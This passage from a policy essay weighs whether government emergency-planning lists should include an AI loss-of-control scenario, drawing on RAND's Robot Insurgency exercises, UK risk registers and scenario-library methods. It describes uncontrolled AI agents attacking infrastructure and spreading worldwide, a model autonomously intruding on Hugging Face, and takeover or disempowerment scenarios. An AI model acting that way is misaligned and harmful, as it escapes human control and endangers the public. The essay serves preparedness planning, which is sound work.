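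This evidence is enough to make loss of control credible by the working group's standard. It is more direct than the evidence available in 2004 for some of the attacks on the list. It does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often loss of control would occur, because the companies were testing hacking ability with safeguards switched off.

### New work for responders

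To be listed, an event also had to require something that the other scenarios did not. For AI loss of control, the best evidence on this comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four that RAND ran with a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts vehicles, robots, water and power across the United States. The participants play the president's senior security advisers, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide.

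Much of what the players asked for would only raise the numbers in existing rows of the requirements table. They wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care, and communications that would work if the normal networks were compromised. A large earthquake requires much the same. Three of their requests look like new rows:

- The government would need people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model within days. Most of them work for private companies.
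- It would need a way to shut down particular robots, vehicles and data centres without shutting down everything. That requires knowing what is installed where, and reaching manufacturers, some of them abroad.
- It would need a channel to the Chinese government for dealing with an AI system that neither country controls.

The cyberattack scenario on the original list covers almost none of this. In that scenario, officials were expected to reassure the public that the internet was safe for business, whereas in Robot Insurgency they might have to tell businesses to disconnect. A scenario of attack by another state, which the list also lacked, would cover more, including long nationwide outages and an opponent that reacts to the response. But it would not require emergency cooperation with a rival power, and it would put less weight on understanding the model itself. The case for making loss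 of control a separate scenario therefore depends on a few important new rows.

China may be more receptive to such contact than the players had reason to assume. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, added preventing loss of control to its AI safety principles in 2025 and called for more agreement on tackling the risk together.

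### Whether a tested response exists

The working group left out nuclear power plant accidents because federal rules already required thorough planning for every plant. That reason does not apply to AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework for governments to analyse the risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are voluntary, and Somani and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks differed on when to escalate.

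Officials in Europe faced the same problem in a different scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the players spent time debating whether they faced one instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to judge the model and had to rely on its developer's account.

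Ordinary cyber security has been enough for incidents the size of the one at Hugging Face, whose systems were repaired without any national plan. That doesn't show it would be enough for a much larger incident. Fire departments routinely handled small chemical spills, but the working group still included chemical attacks because it doubted that the routine response would cope with thousands of casualties.

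### Filling in the template

Robot Insurgency is specific enough to try in the 2006 format. The table uses its details where Smith and colleagues provide them.

| Line | Possible entry | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 26 deaths in the first attack | Usable, but gives no toll for the weeks that follow |
| Infrastructure | Vehicles, robots, water and power at first; factories later | Usable once the writer states which services stop and for how long |
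| Displaced people | No figure | Usable once the writer fixes the length of the outages |
| Cost | No figure | Has to separate damage by the AI system from damage by the response |
| Repeat events | Continuous | Fails: the line assumes separate attacks |
| Recovery time | Months, years or never | Fails if recovery is impossible |
| Geography | Worldwide | Fails: there is no site to cordon off or evacuate |
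| Warning | None before the attack; a week until officials know the cause | Needs two entries instead of one |

Nobody can predict how many people an uncontrolled AI system would kill, and estimates in the literature range from none to everyone. A writer could still fill in the casualty line by choosing a power failure of a certain length, as the working group chose an earthquake of a certain size, and estimating the casualties it would cause. The earthquake scenario's ten days without electricity or drinking water would be a suitable choice.

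But borrowing from the earthquake scenario would mislead planners about where help comes from. After an earthquake, a city can send patients to other states. If the same outage affects every large city at once, there are no unaffected neighbours to help, which was also the problem with borrowing nurses in a pandemic. The nuclear scenario's rule for adapting Washington's casualty estimates to another city has no equivalent here, because the harm depends on which systems a city uses rather than on its population density.

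The format also assumes that an event has a clear start and end. In the January incident, the developer learned of the intrusion about seven months after it happened. A planner would have to decide whether the emergency began with the intrusion, its discovery or the first harm to the public. The end is just as unclear, because officials might believe they had shut down every copy of a system but be unable to prove it. A scenario could replace the single date with a scale of warning levels and state what officials should do at each one. *Signals in the Noise* describes such a scale, running from 0 to 5, devised by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

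The Universal Adversary, the invented enemy behind the original attacks, is also hard to replace. Players in the RAND exercises wanted to know the AI system's motives and how to communicate with it, but the scenario included neither. In the template's section on criminal investigation, there is nobody to arrest, at least at first, though people may still be to blame. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios ranging from accidental to intentional, including those in which someone deliberately releases a system that can act on its own. A scenario writer should therefore leave the cause uncertain at the start, as RAND did, and state when investigators discover it.

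The lack of a heading for harm done by the response, already a problem for influenza, is more serious here, because the response might do most of the harm. An invented example shows why planners need that figure. Suppose that shutting down certain data centres would cost $20 billion. If an uncontrolled AI system is behind an attack, shutting them down at once would prevent $200 billion in damage. Waiting a week, until investigators are certain of the cause, would reduce the damage prevented to $100 billion. If something else is behind the attack, a shutdown achieves nothing. With p as the probability that an AI system is responsible, and amounts in billions of dollars:

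net benefit of acting now = 200p − 20

net benefit of waiting a week = p × (100 − 20) = 80p

The two are equal when p is one sixth. Above that, officials do better to act before they know who is responsible. A real decision would also have to count deaths, such as those of patients whose hospitals lose their computer systems. But the example shows that officials need estimates of what each option would cost and prevent.

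### Who detects, who decides and what they can do

Three groups have already written down assumptions about loss of control. Somani and colleagues studied preparedness in general, and Smith and colleagues tested one crisis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered several futures, including one called "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work).

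| | Somani and colleagues | Smith and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | No single story or date | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 2030 |
| AI system | Autonomous and general-purpose | Many agents spreading worldwide | One or more superintelligent systems |
| Harm | Unintended and potentially catastrophic | 26 deaths at first, then worldwide disruption | Disempowerment or extinction of humanity |
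| Who detects it | Mainly the developers, with limited independent checking | The US government, which needs information from network owners | No reliable means yet; governments would have to develop one |
| Who decides | Unsettled, because there is no clear threshold for an emergency | The president, advised by senior officials | Governments acting together under plans made in advance |
| Time to act | Containment may fail if detection comes late | One week between the attack and knowing its cause | Events move faster than officials can decide |
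| Main options | Rapid containment, reporting rules, escalation plans | Isolate data centres, shut down machines, counterattack, work with China | Prevent it by treaty; as a last resort, shut down the internet and much of the world's computing |

The 2026 incidents support the assumption that detection depends on developers. Hugging Face noticed that an AI system was attacking it, but the public learned whose system it was only ten days later, from OpenAI. RAND's players waited a week. If the developer had been unwilling to come forward, or had not known, investigators might have needed much longer.

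In the RAND exercises, the delay mattered because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If an AI system had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Players also looked for steps that would be sensible whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A response plan could start with those steps. Players could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for recovery.

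The Canadian scenario leaves officials much less to decide. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that once the system can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it. Participants discussed destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses but acknowledged this would cause mass starvation. They concluded that preventing the event mattered most. That may well be right, and it is a reason to negotiate treaties, but it makes the scenario a poor basis for an emergency plan. The cabinet exercises before Hurricane Katrina, in which everything failed at once, had the same weakness. Robot Insurgency is more useful to an emergency manager because its players can still affect the outcome.

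The organisers wrote the event into the premise of each exercise, so none of them is evidence that it will happen. The exercises are useful for the questions that experienced people asked, which makes the mix of players important. Of the 50 people in RAND's four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, who made up 11 of the 12 players in one run. The requests that came up in all four runs, including targeted shutdowns and a channel to China, are therefore more persuasive than those that came up in one or two.

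RAND has material for other AI scenarios too. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of such simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Planners would compare that event with the pandemic already on the list, since most of the medical response would be the same.

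### How quickly the assumptions date

Assumptions about AI can become misleading in months, whereas the influenza figures took years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length of time agents could work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

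Emergency plans take longer than that to write. The 2007 annex allowed agencies 390 days to complete a full set. If the doubling continued at the same rate, the length of time AI agents could work alone would more than triple before the last plan was due.

The experts' conclusions became outdated just as quickly. Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. The January incident, in which a model worked for at least about ten hours, had already happened, but nobody had discovered it. A long run proves little by itself, since a model can spend hours on a short task or fail at the end of a long one. But by December, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Another of the Canadian workshop's scenarios had described agents with roughly that ability in 2030.

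Robot Insurgency has aged better, although its setting of late 2025 to early 2026 has passed. Officials would still have to decide what to shut down before they knew who was responsible, and the Hugging Face attack posed the same problem on a smaller scale. A writer can therefore fix the consequences, such as a ten-day power failure or a week of doubt about the cause, and keep claims about AI abilities in a separate, dated annex. Someone would have to review that annex several times a year, far more often than anyone reviewed the fifteen scenarios.

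## One AI scenario, several, or none

A writer could fit an AI loss-of-control scenario into the 2006 format by adding a few headings and keeping claims about AI in a dated annex. Governments would still have to decide whether to include the scenario on an official list. Britain has so far kept it off its public register, and the United States no longer has a national list.

### Official planning in late 2026

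AI first appeared in Britain's National Risk Register in August 2023. According to Tech Monitor, that edition described the risks as "spanning chronic and acute", and critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) now classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It defines a chronic risk as one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years, and an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood.

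In February 2026 a British member of parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already covered AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say whether anyone plans or rehearses for those scenarios.

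The next edition of the register, published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries. The new ones include cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global computer outage of July 2024. The guide mentions that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. British planners will therefore prepare for some likely consequences of a loss-of-control event, but those entries don't require them to consider an AI system that nobody controls.

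It is reasonable to class AI as a chronic risk, but it could have acute entries as well. Climate change is on the chronic list, and the register also has acute entries for floods and heatwaves. Officials would first have to decide which assessment period to use for AI, because they assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five. An AI system that causes harm without a human attacker does not clearly belong in either group.

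China's leaders have been more explicit about AI risks. The national emergency plan issued in February 2025 mentions AI safety, and in April Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI risks. These statements of intent don't show that China has written a scenario a city could rehearse.

The closest thing to a legal requirement for an AI scenario in the United States is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of a defence act. It directs the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess global catastrophic risks, report to Congress and repeat the report every ten years. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to federal response plans, and then test it in an exercise. RAND's assessment for the government, published in October 2024, covered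 AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. However, the act does not require a separate AI scenario, and ten years is far too long between reports because AI changes in months.

Some states have acted on their own. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) cite California's Senate Bill 53 as one of several legal frameworks behind the growing attention to loss of control. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office may therefore be among the first to hear of a loss-of-control event, and would need to know how to respond.

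### What a place on the list would bring

In Britain, the main benefit of adding an AI entry to the risk register would be to make one department responsible for it. Each risk on the register has a lead government department, which must ensure there are plans for response and recovery. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials in 2026 compared all 23 of the government's response capabilities with planning assumptions based on reasonable worst cases, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the findings. For AI, the government would have to choose between the science department, which knows the technology, and the Cabinet Office, which runs the response to national crises.

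Work on large cyberattacks supports deciding first who is responsible for the plan. Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, in *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, recommend a core planning team with a lead entity and representatives of the organisations that would respond. The team surveys the threats, sets objectives, develops courses of action, drafts a plan and looks for risks to it. The organisations then train with the plan and keep it up to date.

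According to the 2026 framework *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues argued in an October 2025 RAND paper that planning a response to loss of control was urgent. They outlined how to begin, concentrating on the institutions and governance that a response would need. Boudreaux and Vermeer also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercises, so the two RAND publications are not independent support for each other. But starting with institutions and governance makes sense, because a government can decide who is in charge without knowing how an AI system will behave.

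Exercises and money are less certain to follow. Pandemics had been on Britain's register since 2008. Britain has now held its largest ever pandemic exercise, and its new pandemic strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection, according to Defence Online (2026), but both came after COVID-19. Germany's coronavirus scenario brought no money.

Without an official scenario, AI companies' own scenarios may take its place. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises did not treat such events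 as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the companies want to shape the policies leaders will turn to afterwards. Some of what the companies know would be useful to a government. But they have a stake in which measures look practical, much as the armed services did when they helped write the Pentagon's scenarios.

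### Three objections to listing it

One danger of a single story is that planners may fixate on it, as they did on influenza in Britain. Field experiments by Phadnis and colleagues suggest that a single story can also affect experts' investment choices. If the official story is a cyberattack on Los Angeles, money may go to protecting cities' networks and very little to examining AI models.

Writing several versions of a scenario would reduce this problem but not remove it. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method behind the British register, including whether to use more than one scenario for each risk, and will apply the results from 2027. It also says its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. Versions of an AI scenario could likewise differ, for example, in whether the developer cooperates and whether the failure begins abroad.

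A loss-of-control entry might also draw planners' attention away from people who misuse AI and from harms that build up slowly. Misuse is already happening. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of bank customers.

Misuse can have its own scenario if responders would need to do something different. Slow harms fall outside emergency scenarios, and the UK government already covers them in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Officials have limited time, so a dramatic entry could still draw attention away from the others. Listing loss of control together with a misuse scenario would make that less likely.

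The hardest objection to answer is that a plan can create false confidence. A minister with a plan might accept more risk than one without, and the operators at Three Mile Island had passed every required test. Exercises help only if officials let the plan fail during them. The scenario should also state that it covers only events in which people can still regain control. But lacking a plan also causes problems, as when European officials spent their exercise arguing about whether they faced a national crisis.

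### When a sixteenth scenario changes the requirements

The maximum rule, under which the country needs as much of each capability as its most demanding scenario requires, gives a direct test for a new scenario. With R(c) as the existing requirement for capability c and d(c,n) as the amount that a new scenario n requires:

increase in the requirement for c = the larger of 0 and d(c,n) − R(c)

If the increase is zero in every row, the new scenario adds nothing to the requirements, even if it is frightening. The table applies this rule to three AI scenarios, using invented levels from 0 to 3.

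| Capability | Existing fifteen | Loss of control | Crime using AI | AI-designed virus | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergency power and water | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Analysing an unfamiliar AI model | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shutting down selected machines and data centres | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Handling a shared emergency with a rival power | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
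| Tracing a suspect through an AI company's records | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Loss of control raises four requirements, three of them to the highest level. Those three come from what players asked for in the Robot Insurgency exercises. The fourth, tracing a suspect, rises only to 1, and crime using AI then raises it to 3. Once those two scenarios are on the list, the virus raises no requirements, so with these numbers the country needs two AI scenarios. If planners thought the virus could make more people seriously ill than the severe influenza pandemic, the first row would change and they would need the virus scenario too.

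A second version of a scenario, like a new scenario, should be included only if it changes the requirements. Extending a power failure from ten days to thirty would probably increase the fuel and food needed. Moving the first attack from Los Angeles to Chicago would probably not change the requirements.

The rule cannot be used to judge whether the money is well spent. Even if every increase in the table is correct, the event could be so unlikely that spending the same money on hospital beds would save more lives.

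### Matching the response to the cause

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* gives a reason to want more than one AI scenario. It divides the events in which people can still regain control into adversarial cases, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental ones. In an accidental case, many systems might interact too fast for anyone to supervise, for example by competing for electricity or money until a service collapses.

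Accidents and adversaries call for different preparations. Breaking the connection that drives an accident ends it, so Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in share trading or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. An adversary adapts to what responders do, so officials need a planned series of increasingly strong steps and the authority to take them.

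| Severity class | Adversarial: escalating steps | Accidental: circuit-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power or production despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

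The first aim in either case is to contain the system by cutting it off from infrastructure it depends on, such as data centres, networks and power. Officials then have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. The 2006 template has no place for this stage. After an earthquake, a city restores electricity as soon as it can, but here restoring it too early could restart the emergency.

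Gruetzemacher also recommends reducing the harm that containment would cause, for instance by securing supplies of food and medicines. The invented example in the previous section shows why this matters. There, a shutdown cost $20 billion, and acting at once was better than waiting a week if the chance that an AI system was responsible exceeded one in six. If preparation halved the cost to $10 billion, the comparison would become:

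200p − 10 = p × (100 − 10), which gives p = 1/11

Officials could then justify acting on much weaker evidence. They would also do less damage if they turned out to be wrong.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, which limits how far an agency could use it. In Robot Insurgency, players spent a week not knowing who or what was attacking them, and during that time nobody could choose between the framework's two columns. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* makes a similar point, that the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. The class 0 measures overlap enough to use in either case, but the class 2 measures would be very hard to justify without knowing which column applied. The accidental group also includes gradual overdependence on AI, which has no moment when a circuit-breaker could trip.

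### A library of scenarios

A government could also collect many AI scenarios and see which capabilities they have in common. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues set out a method for this in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They object to ranking AI risks by likelihood because experts disagree so widely about the future of AI. Their alternative consists of a scenario library, a procedure for rating capabilities against it, and a choice of rules for turning the ratings into priorities.

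The library covers four classes of threat. Within each class, three yes-or-no questions produce 2³, or eight, combinations.

| Threat class | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated in a few hands? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun improving itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
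| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access concentrated? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety, regardless of likelihood. When several published scenarios fit one combination, they keep the most severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another, so some combinations appear to be empty. These could be useful because they may represent events that nobody has written about.

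A capability is an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to an AI model already in use. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 of them. For each scenario, a rater finds the earliest moment when the capability is needed, when a well-meaning government would know to use it, and when it could still reach its target. The rater then answers three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for the capability?
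- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it?

Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major). Externalities (X), the harm done by using the capability, run from 1 (only money and effort spent) to 3 (damage that lasts for years). Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 (national or systemic), 2 (global catastrophe) or 3 (threat to human existence).

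Suppose a rater assesses one capability in four invented scenarios:

| Scenario | A | N | E | X | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | No | – | – | – | 1 |

A capability's score under a given rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule's conditions. A government can choose the rule that fits its priorities.

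| Rule | Conditions | What it favours | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E at least 2, X at most 2 | Help without severe side effects | 2 of 4 |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X at most 2 | Changing the course of the crisis | 1 of 4 |
| Do-no-harm | E at least 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort | 1 of 4 |
| Load-bearing | N, E at least 2 | Help that nothing else can replace | 2 of 4 |
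| Worst-case | N, E at least 2, S = 3 | Insurance against existential events | 1 of 4 |

A rule never adds effectiveness and harm into one number, so a drastic measure cannot hide its side effects behind a high average.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings of each. They did the rating themselves and describe the results as illustrative.

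Loss of control required the most capabilities. One or more of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13, meaning that each was at least partly effective and had no substitute. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". That conclusion is too strong, because their definition of "necessary" includes any capability that other measures depend on. A government that could isolate one data centre but not a whole network might still save a hospital.

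Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions scored 0.04, or roughly one of the 28 scenarios, while containing a deployed model scored 0.32, or about nine. Coordination helps in many crises but seldom stops one. Appointing a lead agency is therefore a sensible first step because it is cheap, but it is not enough on its own.

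Governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities mostly in advance. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The smaller gaps for biology and cyberattacks are to be expected, because health services and cyber security teams already exist. The pattern also agrees with the RAND exercises, in which the requests that looked new mostly concerned AI models and the machines they run on.

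Preparing for existential events as well as global catastrophes added only one kind of action, the containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. If larger studies confirm this, preparing for the very worst cases would require few additional actions.

### Limits of the library

A complete set of ratings would need 1,820 assessments (65 × 28) from each rater, each with several judgements. Mengesha and colleagues suggest dividing the work among experts and perhaps using language models, once someone has checked the models against experts. They acknowledge that ratings for actions no government has taken are informed guesses.

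The problem of counting scenarios returns here, because adding more scenarios of one kind changes the scores. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the make-up of the library implicitly weights the results. Because the four classes are nearly equal in size, concentration of power counts about as much as cyberattacks, although no one has argued that the two are equally likely or equally harmful. Critics can see this choice in the published sampling questions, whereas the 2004 working group never let them see how it made its own.

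The choice of questions may matter more. None of them covers warning time, the length of an outage or whether the developer cooperates, though these probably determine what responders need. Three of the classes include a question about whether anyone intended the outcome, but loss of control does not, so the library does not systematically separate accidents from deliberate releases. A revised version could replace one question in each class with one closer to an emergency manager's concerns.

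Other collections have a related weakness, which is that they contain only scenarios people have already imagined. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, Stix and colleagues' *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 loss-of-control scenarios, and compared them by severity and by how long the loss of control lasts. This is a good way to organise existing scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues also drew every scenario from published sources, so their library can show that a combination has no scenario but cannot supply one.

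They cite the fifteen scenarios as a warning, a fixed set "still shaping a capability list long after the threat picture had moved". They wrongly describe that list, the Target Capabilities List of 2007, as still in use. The government replaced it with the core capabilities in 2011. The warning is fair for the years from 2007 to 2011, and the scenarios may still have some influence, since many of the core capabilities resemble the earlier ones. But an American agency that wanted to adopt the method would have to attach it to the core capabilities or to new scenarios under section 745, the law that lets FEMA write them.

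They also say the twelve attacks among the fifteen scenarios skewed the capability list. GAO found that most of the capabilities served every kind of hazard, which suggests the effect was modest.

### Disease X and planning without a story

A list can also include a placeholder for an unknown threat. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases to represent a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Its inclusion encouraged research on methods that could work against many diseases, such as vaccines that can be adapted quickly.

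Britain now uses Disease X in its risk register, assuming that up to half the population falls ill and putting the likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent. Half the population was also the assumption for influenza in 2017, so the figure for the unknown disease was carried over from influenza. This is hard to avoid, because hospitals need an estimate of patient numbers to plan.

An AI placeholder would work the same way. It could assume that power and payments fail for ten days and that nobody knows the cause for a week, while leaving the AI system and its purpose unspecified. But planners for Disease X can draw on centuries of experience with epidemics, from which doctors have learned how diseases spread and what patients need. No one has dealt with a large loss-of-control event, so an AI placeholder would leave much more unknown.

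The remaining option is to build capabilities without writing an AI scenario. Brian Jackson of RAND argues for something close to this in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), which proposes making resilience and risk management core parts of national AI strategy. The British guide follows the same reasoning in advising planners to prepare for consequences that many risks share. Backup power, for example, is useful whatever cuts the supply. Without an AI scenario, however, a government is less likely to hire people who can analyse an unfamiliar model, or to work out which data centres it can lawfully close.

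Congress could require a particular capability without any scenario. Curi mentions a bill with bipartisan support that would require a kill switch on advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A scenario would help by showing which systems have to stop and which ones hospitals need to keep running.

| Design | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
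| One fixed scenario | Robot Insurgency, if FEMA adopted it | Agencies can repeat it and compare results | Plans come to fit a single story |
| A family with varied assumptions | Davis's method for war scenarios | Shows which assumptions make a plan fail | Still covers only one kind of event |
| A library revised at agreed signposts | Mengesha and colleagues | Shows which capabilities recur across very different events | Slow to rate, and the selection affects the scores |
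| A placeholder | Disease X | Keeps an unknown cause on the list, with an owner | Borrows its figures from known events |
| Capabilities without a scenario | The core capabilities of 2011 | Useful in many emergencies and avoids disputes about the story | Sets no quantities and can miss work specific to AI |

These designs can be combined. Exercises need a story, and a small family of loss-of-control scenarios would supply several without confusing the people who rehearse them. A library is too large for exercises but well suited to choosing the family and identifying what it leaves out. Each scenario in the family could also begin with the cause unknown, as in a placeholder, because officials would probably first encounter the event that way.

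Revision is the least developed part of the library. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit the library at signposts agreed in advance, but they do not specify any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that could serve as signposts, including deception and manipulation by AI systems. People will disagree about whether a system has reached one, the same problem Mengesha and colleagues find with the thresholds AI companies set for themselves. A fixed review date would help because the review would happen even if people could not agree that a signpost had been reached.
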